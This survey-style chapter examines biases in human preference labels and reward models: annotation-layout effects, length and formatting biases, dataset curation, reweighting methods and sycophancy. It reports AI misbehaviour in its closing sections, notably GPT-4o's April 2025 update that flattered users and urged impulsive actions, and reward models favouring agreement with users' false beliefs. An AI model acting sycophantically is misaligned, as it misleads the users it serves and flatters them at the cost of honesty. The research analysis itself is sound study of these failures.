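Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can give biased labels if the task pushes everyone in the same direction. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Annotation Sensitivity* with an experiment on the 3,000 tweets that Eckman and colleagues later used for PAIR. They randomly assigned 917 American Prolific members to five layouts of the same task, labeling each tweet for offensive language and for hate speech. Each layout produced about 9,000 annotations.

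| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

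Annotators were assigned to layouts at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the differences in rates. The single screen had the lowest rates for both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. Nobody knows which layout produces answers closest to people's considered judgment.

The effects carried over to models trained on the labels. On a test set that mixed all five layouts, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language, while the other four had 79.2% to 80.2%. The other four models' predictions also agreed more with one another than with those of the single-screen model. However, models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, so they seem to have learned some of the differences between layouts, but not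 each layout's exact pattern of labels.

Instructions can shift labels for a whole project. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The conditions in which annotators work could also bias their labels. In Kern and colleagues' data, annotators applied each kind of label less often when it came in the second half of the session. The researchers suggest tiredness as one reason later labels gave weaker results.

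Under Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, long-term stress would have a similar effect. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people under stress, and stress raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the average label moves by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, that is 3 percentage points. The stress might come from the prompts themselves, such as those about self-harm, or carry over from other work, such as sorting violent content.

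Most reports of strain concern content moderators rather than people who compare answers, but researchers could use datasets with timestamps and annotator identities to test whether strain affects comparisons too. If it does, an annotator's preferences should drift during a session or as they see more disturbing material, and several annotators' preferences should shift together when their working conditions change. If the drift disappears after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, strain is a less likely explanation.

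### How much demographic traits explain

Some evidence suggests that the make-up of a pool matters less than these examples imply. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments on everyday situations. For each situation, ten people chose between two possible actions. Raters in all the recorded demographic groups chose actions that expressed a given trait at similar rates. In PRISM, identity was only weakly related to what people discussed. Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

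Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular cases. Two groups may choose the assertive action equally often but in different situations, and a reward model learns from the individual cases. The study with 23,000 judgments also recommends repeating the work with more people from more cultures.

Petrova and colleagues found larger differences, mainly by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 54. Ranks exaggerate such differences when models have similar scores, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

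A trait can explain very little about individuals and still cause a serious bias in a large dataset. Suppose users fall into two equal groups, one that prefers answer A 55% of the time and one that prefers it 45% of the time. Knowing a person's group then explains only 1% of the variance in individual labels, and most researchers would call the trait unimportant. But if 80% of annotators come from the first group, the measured preference for A approaches 53% as the dataset grows, instead of the true 50%. That 3-point error is as large as the standard error of a random sample of only about 280 people.

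If demographic traits really are almost unrelated to the labels, a demographically unbalanced pool does little harm, and correcting it by balancing or weighting would help little. The bias could then come from traits that censuses don't record, such as people's reasons for taking labeling work or their willingness to agree with the researchers. Eckman and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for traits that affect both who becomes an annotator and how they label, and to collect data on those traits along with the labels.

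## Length, formatting and other style biases in reward models

Annotators also respond to how an answer looks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and colleagues, who found that annotators across open preference datasets chose the longer of two answers 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models trained on such labels turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

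Preferring longer answers is partly justified, because they often contain more information, and on a question-and-answer forum length can reflect the author's effort. The preference is a bias only to the extent that it would disappear if annotators judged on reflection.

### How a mild lean becomes a strong rule

A bias toward longer answers can grow even if the reward model learns the annotators' preferences perfectly. Suppose the log odds that an annotator chooses the longer answer equal $q + 0.5$, where $q$ is how much better the longer answer is and 0.5 is the effect of length. If $q$ is normally distributed across pairs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, annotators choose the longer answer about 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly scores the longer answer higher whenever $q$ exceeds −0.5, which happens in 69% of pairs. The bias grows because the model's ranking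 has none of the random variation in annotators' choices. When two answers are equally good, annotators choose the longer one 62% of the time, but the model scores it higher every time.

A reward model with few training examples or little capacity can add to the length bias in the labels by using length as an easy cue. More data and larger models can remove this added bias, but the bias learned from the labels remains.

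### Changing one feature at a time

A correlation between length and reward does not show that the model rewards length itself, because the longer answers may also be better. Counterfactual tests avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies such tests to length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork AI.

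The reward models gave the version with lists a higher score in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People also preferred lists, so their choices rarely differed from the models' on that feature. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed more than half the time. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

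The 39.4% probably overstates how often the models were wrong, because a majority of three people is a noisy measure. If 60% of all people prefer one version, a majority of three will pick the other version 35% of the time. A model that always picked the version most people prefer would then appear wrong in 35% of such pairs. The correlations are stronger evidence, because random variation in people's choices would pull their correlation toward zero but would not make it negative.

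In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer had them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Jargon was less strongly related to people's choices in the rewritten pairs than in the training labels, possibly because jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expertise, which annotators value. If so, a reward model that gives higher scores for jargon itself has learned to reward the wrong feature, even though the labels are accurate.

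To reduce these biases, the researchers also rewrote rejected answers from the training data to contain more of a feature, such as jargon, and trained the model further on pairs in which the original chosen answer beat the rewritten one. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Because the feature always counts against an answer in the new pairs, they push the model away from it whether or not the model had favored it too much. On lists, the model had roughly matched people from the start.

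### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested how much scale alone can improve reward models. They collected answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. They paired answers to the same question that had different vote totals, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra vote, and got about 15 million preference pairs. They then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on 12 test sets.

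| Kind of test | Examples | Effect of more training pairs on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | factual errors inserted into good answers; polished answers that miss the question | fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | mathematics, code, factual knowledge, following instructions | 1.5B: no improvement on any test; 7B: slight improvement on some, worse on others; 72B: improvement throughout |
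| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, labels from trained annotators, labels from GPT-4 | soon flat, or rising |

The tests with planted flaws combined good presentation with bad content. Training on more votes of the same kind lowered the loss on these tests, which suggests that much of the weakness was learner error. On the objective tests, more data helped consistently only when the model was large enough to judge the content.

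The subjective results are harder to interpret. A flat loss could mean the model has reached the limit set by random variation. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of guessing. A rising loss needs another explanation. Either the scores become overconfident, or the forum voters and the people who labeled the test want different things.

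To see whether style was the cause, Wang, Lin and colleagues predicted each test label from the difference in reward and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. Including style made little difference for the trained annotators' labels. For Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, it lowered the loss considerably, and by more as the reward model trained on more pairs. These labels thus favored style, while the reward model's own lean toward it was weakening. With style accounted for, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels. But more training pairs still didn't improve the subjective results, so style explains only part of the pattern. The researchers suspect that the preferences of forum voters and the test labelers also conflict in other ways.

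### Which part of the length bias scale removed

Wang, Lin and colleagues also measured length bias on forum pairs that they had kept out of training. Being the longer answer in a pair correlated with getting more votes, and correlated more strongly with getting the higher score from the models. The second correlation fell as data and model size grew.

The reward model reached 82% accuracy very early on pairs where the longer answer had won the vote, and it stayed near that level. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, accuracy began at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

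If the longer answer wins a share $s$ of the votes, these early figures mean that the model scored the longer answer higher in a share

$$0.82\,s + 0.43\,(1-s)$$

of pairs. For $s = 0.6$, a typical value in other preference datasets, that is 66%. In fact, the early model favored long answers more often than the votes did for any $s$ below about 0.70. With accuracy on the first group fixed at 82% and $s$ at 0.6, the excess would vanish once accuracy on the second group reached 73%.

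Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the votes' correlation with length as "consistently lower" than the models', so the decline narrowed the gap but did not close it. Learner error may not explain all of the remaining gap. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect model favored the longer answer in 69% of pairs, although annotators did so in only 60%. Learner error accounts for the part that fell as data and size grew. The votes' own lean toward length comes from how people vote on the forum, and collecting more votes only measures it more precisely.

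The decline also changed which answers the reward models selected. The researchers generated 256 answers to each test prompt and had each reward model pick one. The picks became shorter as training progressed, and the 72-billion model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion one. The best amount of training differed between two benchmarks that use AI judges. On Arena Hard, which instructs the judge to value concise answers, scores rose until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions don't mention length, the 72-billion model did best after only 0.6 million pairs, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have concluded that the other 14 million didn't help. The model's uncorrected AlpacaEval scores closely followed the length of its picks.

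Forum votes can also serve as a first stage of training before a smaller set of purpose-made labels. With about 7,000 pairs in the second stage, starting from the vote-trained 7-billion-parameter model instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy on one test of polished but wrong answers from 63.8% to 82.4%. With 800,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 80.5%. For the 72-billion-parameter model with 800,000 pairs, it fell slightly, from 83.2% to 81.9%. The votes helped most when labels were scarce or the model was small, as one would expect if they mainly reduce learner error.

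### How much came from curation

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source and kept 26 million after checking the labels. They then trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The checking had two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs, human annotators verified labels under a strict protocol. The researchers tested a reward model trained on the data so far against these verified labels, and where it erred, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. A group of language models labeled those pairs, with verified examples as a guide. The second stage involved no humans. The pipeline kept a pair if the current reward model's preference matched its label, and otherwise used the language models to decide. A further filter used a reward model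 trained only on human-verified pairs.

The researchers tested the effects of data quantity and curation separately on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't raise the reward model's average benchmark score above that of the seed model they had started from. Once curation had improved the labels, adding pairs kept raising the score. After training on only 1.8% of the mixture, about 290,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

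In *WorldPM*, by contrast, millions of unfiltered forum votes did help, but the two experiments differed in their starting models and labels. The WorldPM models began with no preference training, so more data could still remove a lot of learner error, while Skywork's seed model had already trained on a good dataset. Much of the public preference data that Skywork drew on was also labeled by language models, whose mistakes are likely to repeat across datasets.

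The type of checking also mattered. The table shows the average benchmark score after one round of human checking under three sets of working conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model, no new checking | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

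Models trained on the three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the first gain may be due to chance. A second annotator who sees only the two answers adds little, because they are prone to the same errors as the first. Looking up a fact or running the code gives the annotator information that the original label lacked. In a related comparison, labels that language models produced without human examples improved the score by only 0.1 points.

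Liu, Zeng and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back into training, which improved the scores further. Wang, Lin and colleagues used a separate reward model as a filter and trained a model on the forum pairs whose votes the filter strongly disagreed with. The trained model chose the worse answer on 84% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test. They interpret this as a sign that the rejected votes express real but opposite preferences. However, because the pairs were selected for contradicting the filter, a model trained on them would learn the reverse of the filter's preferences even if the votes had been random. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs therefore gives them the filter's labels, which helps only to the extent that the filter is accurate.

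Automatic checking can also preserve a shared bias. One such check keeps a pair only if the reward model agrees with its original label. If the labels and the model are each wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of each other, only about 6% of the kept pairs are wrong. If they are wrong on the same pairs, perhaps because both favor long answers, they agree on every pair, and 20% of the kept pairs are still wrong.

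### Better judgment or less bias

RM-Bench, a widely used test, shows how much style still affects reward models. Each item has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. The correct answer is more detailed or formatted in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more detailed or formatted in the Hard ones. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

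The last two columns of the table convert accuracies to log odds, where 0 means 50% and 1 means 73%. The weight on correctness is the log odds of the Normal accuracy. The weight on style is half the difference between the log odds of the Easy and Hard accuracies. Both weights are rough measures, especially when accuracy is close to 100%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight on correctness | Weight on style |
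|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 |

All the V2 models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, so the differences between them come from the size and quality of the starting model, not from the labels. Increasing the starting model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in the Qwen family raised Hard accuracy by 15 points.

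The two Llama models with 8 billion parameters allow a comparison of old and new data. Hard accuracy rose from 49% to 87%, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy halved. By these measures, the improvement came from better recognition of correct answers, because the weight on correctness nearly tripled while the weight on style did not fall. Correct answers now outscore incorrect ones by so much that style seldom changes which answer scores higher. But a policy in training often produces many answers of similar quality, and style could still determine which of those scores highest.

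### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in five reward models, including three from the Skywork-V2 series. To test for length bias, they used grade-school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a correct one padded to about 480. A model without length bias should prefer the padded correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the short correct answer.

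An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Other biases had received less attention from developers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Among incorrect answers, they scored confident ones higher than hesitant ones. Their scores also depended on the correct option's position in a list. Fein and colleagues compared rewards with how typical each text was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between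 0.2 and 0.4. The rewards may partly reflect which language models wrote the answers in the training data.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from Chatbot Arena votes in which style favors the answer that the user rejected. Five reward models matched the user's choice on an average of 33% of these pairs. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model matched it on 23%, although it scored 60% on the Hard part of RM-Bench.

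A score below 50% on such a test doesn't by itself prove that a model favors style more than users do, because the test contains only votes that went against style, and some of those are random. In the earlier example with a length pull of 0.5, a model that had learned the annotators' preferences perfectly would agree with about 50% of the votes for shorter answers, and a model with no length bias would agree with about 71%. The observed 33% is below both figures, which suggests that the models favor style more than users do. However, both figures depend on the numbers assumed in the example.

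### Corrections without new preference pairs

Researchers can reduce some of these biases in a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for padded and concise versions of the same answers. They then removed the component in that direction from every activation before the model computed its score. When the model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the penalty for hesitant wording. It could not reduce the models' tendency to reward agreement with a user's mistakes without also reducing their tendency to reward agreement with users who were right.

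Liu, Miao and colleagues instead adjusted the final layer, which turns activations into a score, and chose which features to correct by looking at each new dataset. Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3 points on the Hard part of RM-Bench and 18.0 points on the Chatbot Arena test. They also trained two small language models against one of the reward models, with and without the correction.

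| Language model | Stage | Average words | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | before training | 274 | 4.24 |
| | trained on original rewards | 331 | 4.29 |
| | trained on corrected rewards | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3B | before training | 301 | 3.85 |
| | trained on original rewards | 318 | 4.02 |
| | trained on corrected rewards | 291 | 4.01 |

With the original rewards, Qwen's answers became a fifth longer, but their quality hardly changed. An AI model judged the quality, so these scores may also have a style bias.

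Another approach keeps the same preference pairs but weights them differently. In a dataset where the longer answer wins 60% of the time, weighting those pairs by $0.5/0.6$ and the others by $0.5/0.4$ would make length alone useless as a predictor. But length and quality are related, so this also penalizes answers that won because they contained more information. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted by length alone, the model overcorrected and scored higher on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. It also lost more accuracy on a general benchmark than it did with their own method.

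Their method, which they call patterning, derives the weights from the effect of each pair on the trained model. They began with a 9-billion reward model trained on 74,508 of the older Skywork pairs and sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the data. For each training pair $j$ and each part $i$ of RM-Bench, they calculated

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

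where $\phi_i$ is the loss on that part of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. If versions that do well on the pair also tend to do well on the Hard comparisons, then giving the pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The researchers set a target of higher loss on Easy comparisons and lower loss on Hard ones, and solved for the smallest change in weights that would achieve it to a first approximation. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels. Finally, they trained the reward model again from the start on the reweighted data.

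| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight on correctness | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.80 | 0.38 |

By the same rough measures as before, reweighting cut the weight on style by two thirds and left the weight on correctness almost unchanged. This is nearly the reverse of what curation did for the Llama models. The pairs already contained enough information to train a less biased model, but reweighting did not make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

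The new weights also reduced accuracy on Easy comparisons from 96% to 52% for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 because they teach the model to favor long answers, but they also teach it not to reward needless refusals. Setting their weights back to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and preserved the gain on Hard comparisons. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject area, nearly avoided the problem, but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard comparisons and lost 4.3 points on the general benchmark, where the simpler target lost 1.4.

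Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but developers can partly reuse them across models. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

Patterning needs no new preference pairs, but it does need outside information. It uses the correct answers in RM-Bench to determine which way the model is biased. Without them, the 74,508 labels would provide no basis for preferring one set of weights to another. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also used RM-Bench to measure the improvement and consulted the general benchmark when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

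## Sycophancy and ChatGPT's user ratings

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's stated or implied view even though the view is wrong. The same sentence may agree with one user and contradict another, whereas its length and formatting are the same for both.

Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that chat models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same tendency in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, they found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. In 2025, something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

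### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under any answer. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that it had trained partly on these clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

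The thumbs data entered training as an additional reward signal, alongside signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the failure. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

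Several changes can easily do harm together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose an agreeing answer earns 0.25 less total reward than a correction, and each of three changes adds 0.1 to the agreeing answer's reward. Any one change leaves the correction ahead by 0.15, but all three put the agreeing answer ahead by 0.05. OpenAI has published no such figures, so the example only illustrates how its account could be right.

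Before release, offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, gave no cause for alarm, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

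The A/B tests could not have provided an independent check on the thumbs data. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users reward agreement, the tests have the same bias as the training signal. Testing the new model on ten times as many users would have measured its popularity more precisely, but would not have removed any such bias. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behavior, and a few of them noticed a problem that did not show up in the aggregate numbers.

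OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B test results are good.

### Who clicks and what a click measures

Thumbs ratings can suffer from selection bias, since most answers get no rating and the users who click may differ from those who don't. Suppose that agreeing answers and corrections each satisfy 60% of the users who receive them. Suppose also that users rate an answer 2% of the time, except that users dissatisfied with a correction do so 4% of the time because contradiction annoys them. The thumbs-up share is then 60% for agreeing answers and 43% for corrections, although users were equally satisfied with both.

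Timing adds to the selection bias because people usually rate an answer right after reading it. Someone who follows bad advice and regrets it a month later is unlikely to go back and change the rating, so the data contain mostly first impressions. OpenAI has not published how often people rate answers or how raters differ from other users, so nobody outside the company can estimate the size of this bias.

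Measurement bias would remain even if every user rated every answer, because a click records how much someone liked an answer rather than whether it was good for them, which is the target. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover that the advice was wrong, but those who never find out may stay satisfied.

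Experiments confirm that people can like answers that don't benefit them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. Sycophantic answers made participants more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

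*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one OpenAI model under four sets of instructions, measuring its accuracy and popularity. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the four versions. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the version without special instructions and the most sycophantic version did not differ significantly.

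Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. The instruction to prioritize accuracy may also have made the model sound colder, and neither task gave users much chance to benefit from its accuracy. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. Still, a developer who trained on these satisfaction ratings would have favored other versions over the one that best resisted false claims.

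### How optimization amplifies a lean toward agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They assume unlimited labels and capacity, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. Write β for the optimization pressure, which is the inverse of the penalty strength λ in the first section. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and divides by $Z = E[e^{\beta r}]$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With all averages taken over the starting model's answers, the change in the rate of agreement is

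$$\frac{E[A\,e^{\beta r}]}{Z} - E[A] = \frac{E[A\,e^{\beta r}] - E[A]\,E[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

Because $Z$ is positive, training raises sycophancy on this prompt exactly when agreement and $e^{\beta r}$ are positively correlated among the answers the starting model would give.

The algebra is the same as in Meng's formula for surveys, with $e^{\beta r}$ replacing the indicator for whether a person's response is recorded. In effect, training takes a biased sample of the starting model's answers, and answers with higher reward are more likely to be included.

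If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. A starting model that agrees half the time would then agree 60% of the time after training at β = 1 and about 88% at β = 5. The table gives results for other starting models, assuming that all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections another.

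| Starting rate of agreement | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 5% | 7% | 29% | 75% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

A model that almost never endorses the false belief at the start is fairly unlikely to learn to endorse it under mild pressure, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Strong pressure can still lead the model to endorse it.

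More labels make the outcome more predictable but not better. If a developer estimates the gap from 100 labels and trains at β = 5, the 95% range for the gap runs from almost zero to 0.8, so the policy could agree anywhere from 51% to 98% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the range for the agreement rate is 86% to 90%, and with a million it is 88.2% to 88.6%.

### What the labels must contain

When the pressure β is low, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the rate of agreement changes by approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. Here $p$ is the starting rate and Δ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections, so weak training raises sycophancy whenever Δ is positive. With $p = 0.5$, Δ = 0.4 and β = 1, the approximation gives an increase of 10 percentage points, close to the exact figure.

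To find the sign of Δ from the labels, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define a mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair has one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correction $y_0$. The statistic is the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing one,

$$B = E_{y_1,\,y_0}\!\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1)}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, each of these log odds equals $r(y_1) - r(y_0)$, so $B$ equals Δ. Otherwise, a positive $B$ still guarantees a positive Δ as long as the misfit is small enough. For example, when all the probabilities involved lie between 10% and 90%, a $B$ of 0.4 is enough if the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

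Because $B$ averages log odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are subtle and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09, so very weak training makes the model less sycophantic. Once β passes about 0.1, the effect reverses, because less blatant flattery remains to be removed and the growth in subtle agreement outweighs its decline. At β = 5, a model that began at 50% agrees 87% of the time. Training can also increase sycophancy when weak and reduce it when strong, if a few corrections receive exceptionally high rewards. A test at one value of β therefore may not predict the result at another.

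Balancing the opinions in the prompts does not remove this bias. If raters favor answers that agree with the user, $B$ is positive for prompts from both supporters and opponents of a policy. Adding prompts from the other side of a debate may cancel a political slant in the labels, but it also gives the reward model more examples in which raters preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why raters might have such a preference. An agreeing answer can feel kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same false belief and think the answer is correct. If the second reason matters, the bias should be largest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they give thumbs ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have not tested this conjecture.

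### Tests on public reward models

The paper also measures how often real reward models favor agreement. The prompts were factual questions with a hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to a correct answer the model had just given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored every answer.

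On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, so it did not fall with model size. However, the two sets of instructions may also have produced answers in different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore reflect one of the style biases described earlier.

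They then divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N increased, the share of sycophantic picks rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. Best-of-N selection depends only on how the answers rank, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect when nothing else affects the ranking. If a model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correction, picking the best of five answers returns an agreeing one 97% of the time.

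The same reward models measured the gap and selected the answers, so the test shows that a gap found on one model's answers carries over to another's, but not that biased labels caused the gap. On most prompts the reward was higher for the correction, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts.

### Do preference labels favor agreement?

Agreement is often the right response, so counting how often the agreeable answer wins does not measure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how agreeable each answer was in three public preference datasets. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

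| Kind of claim | Anthropic's HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

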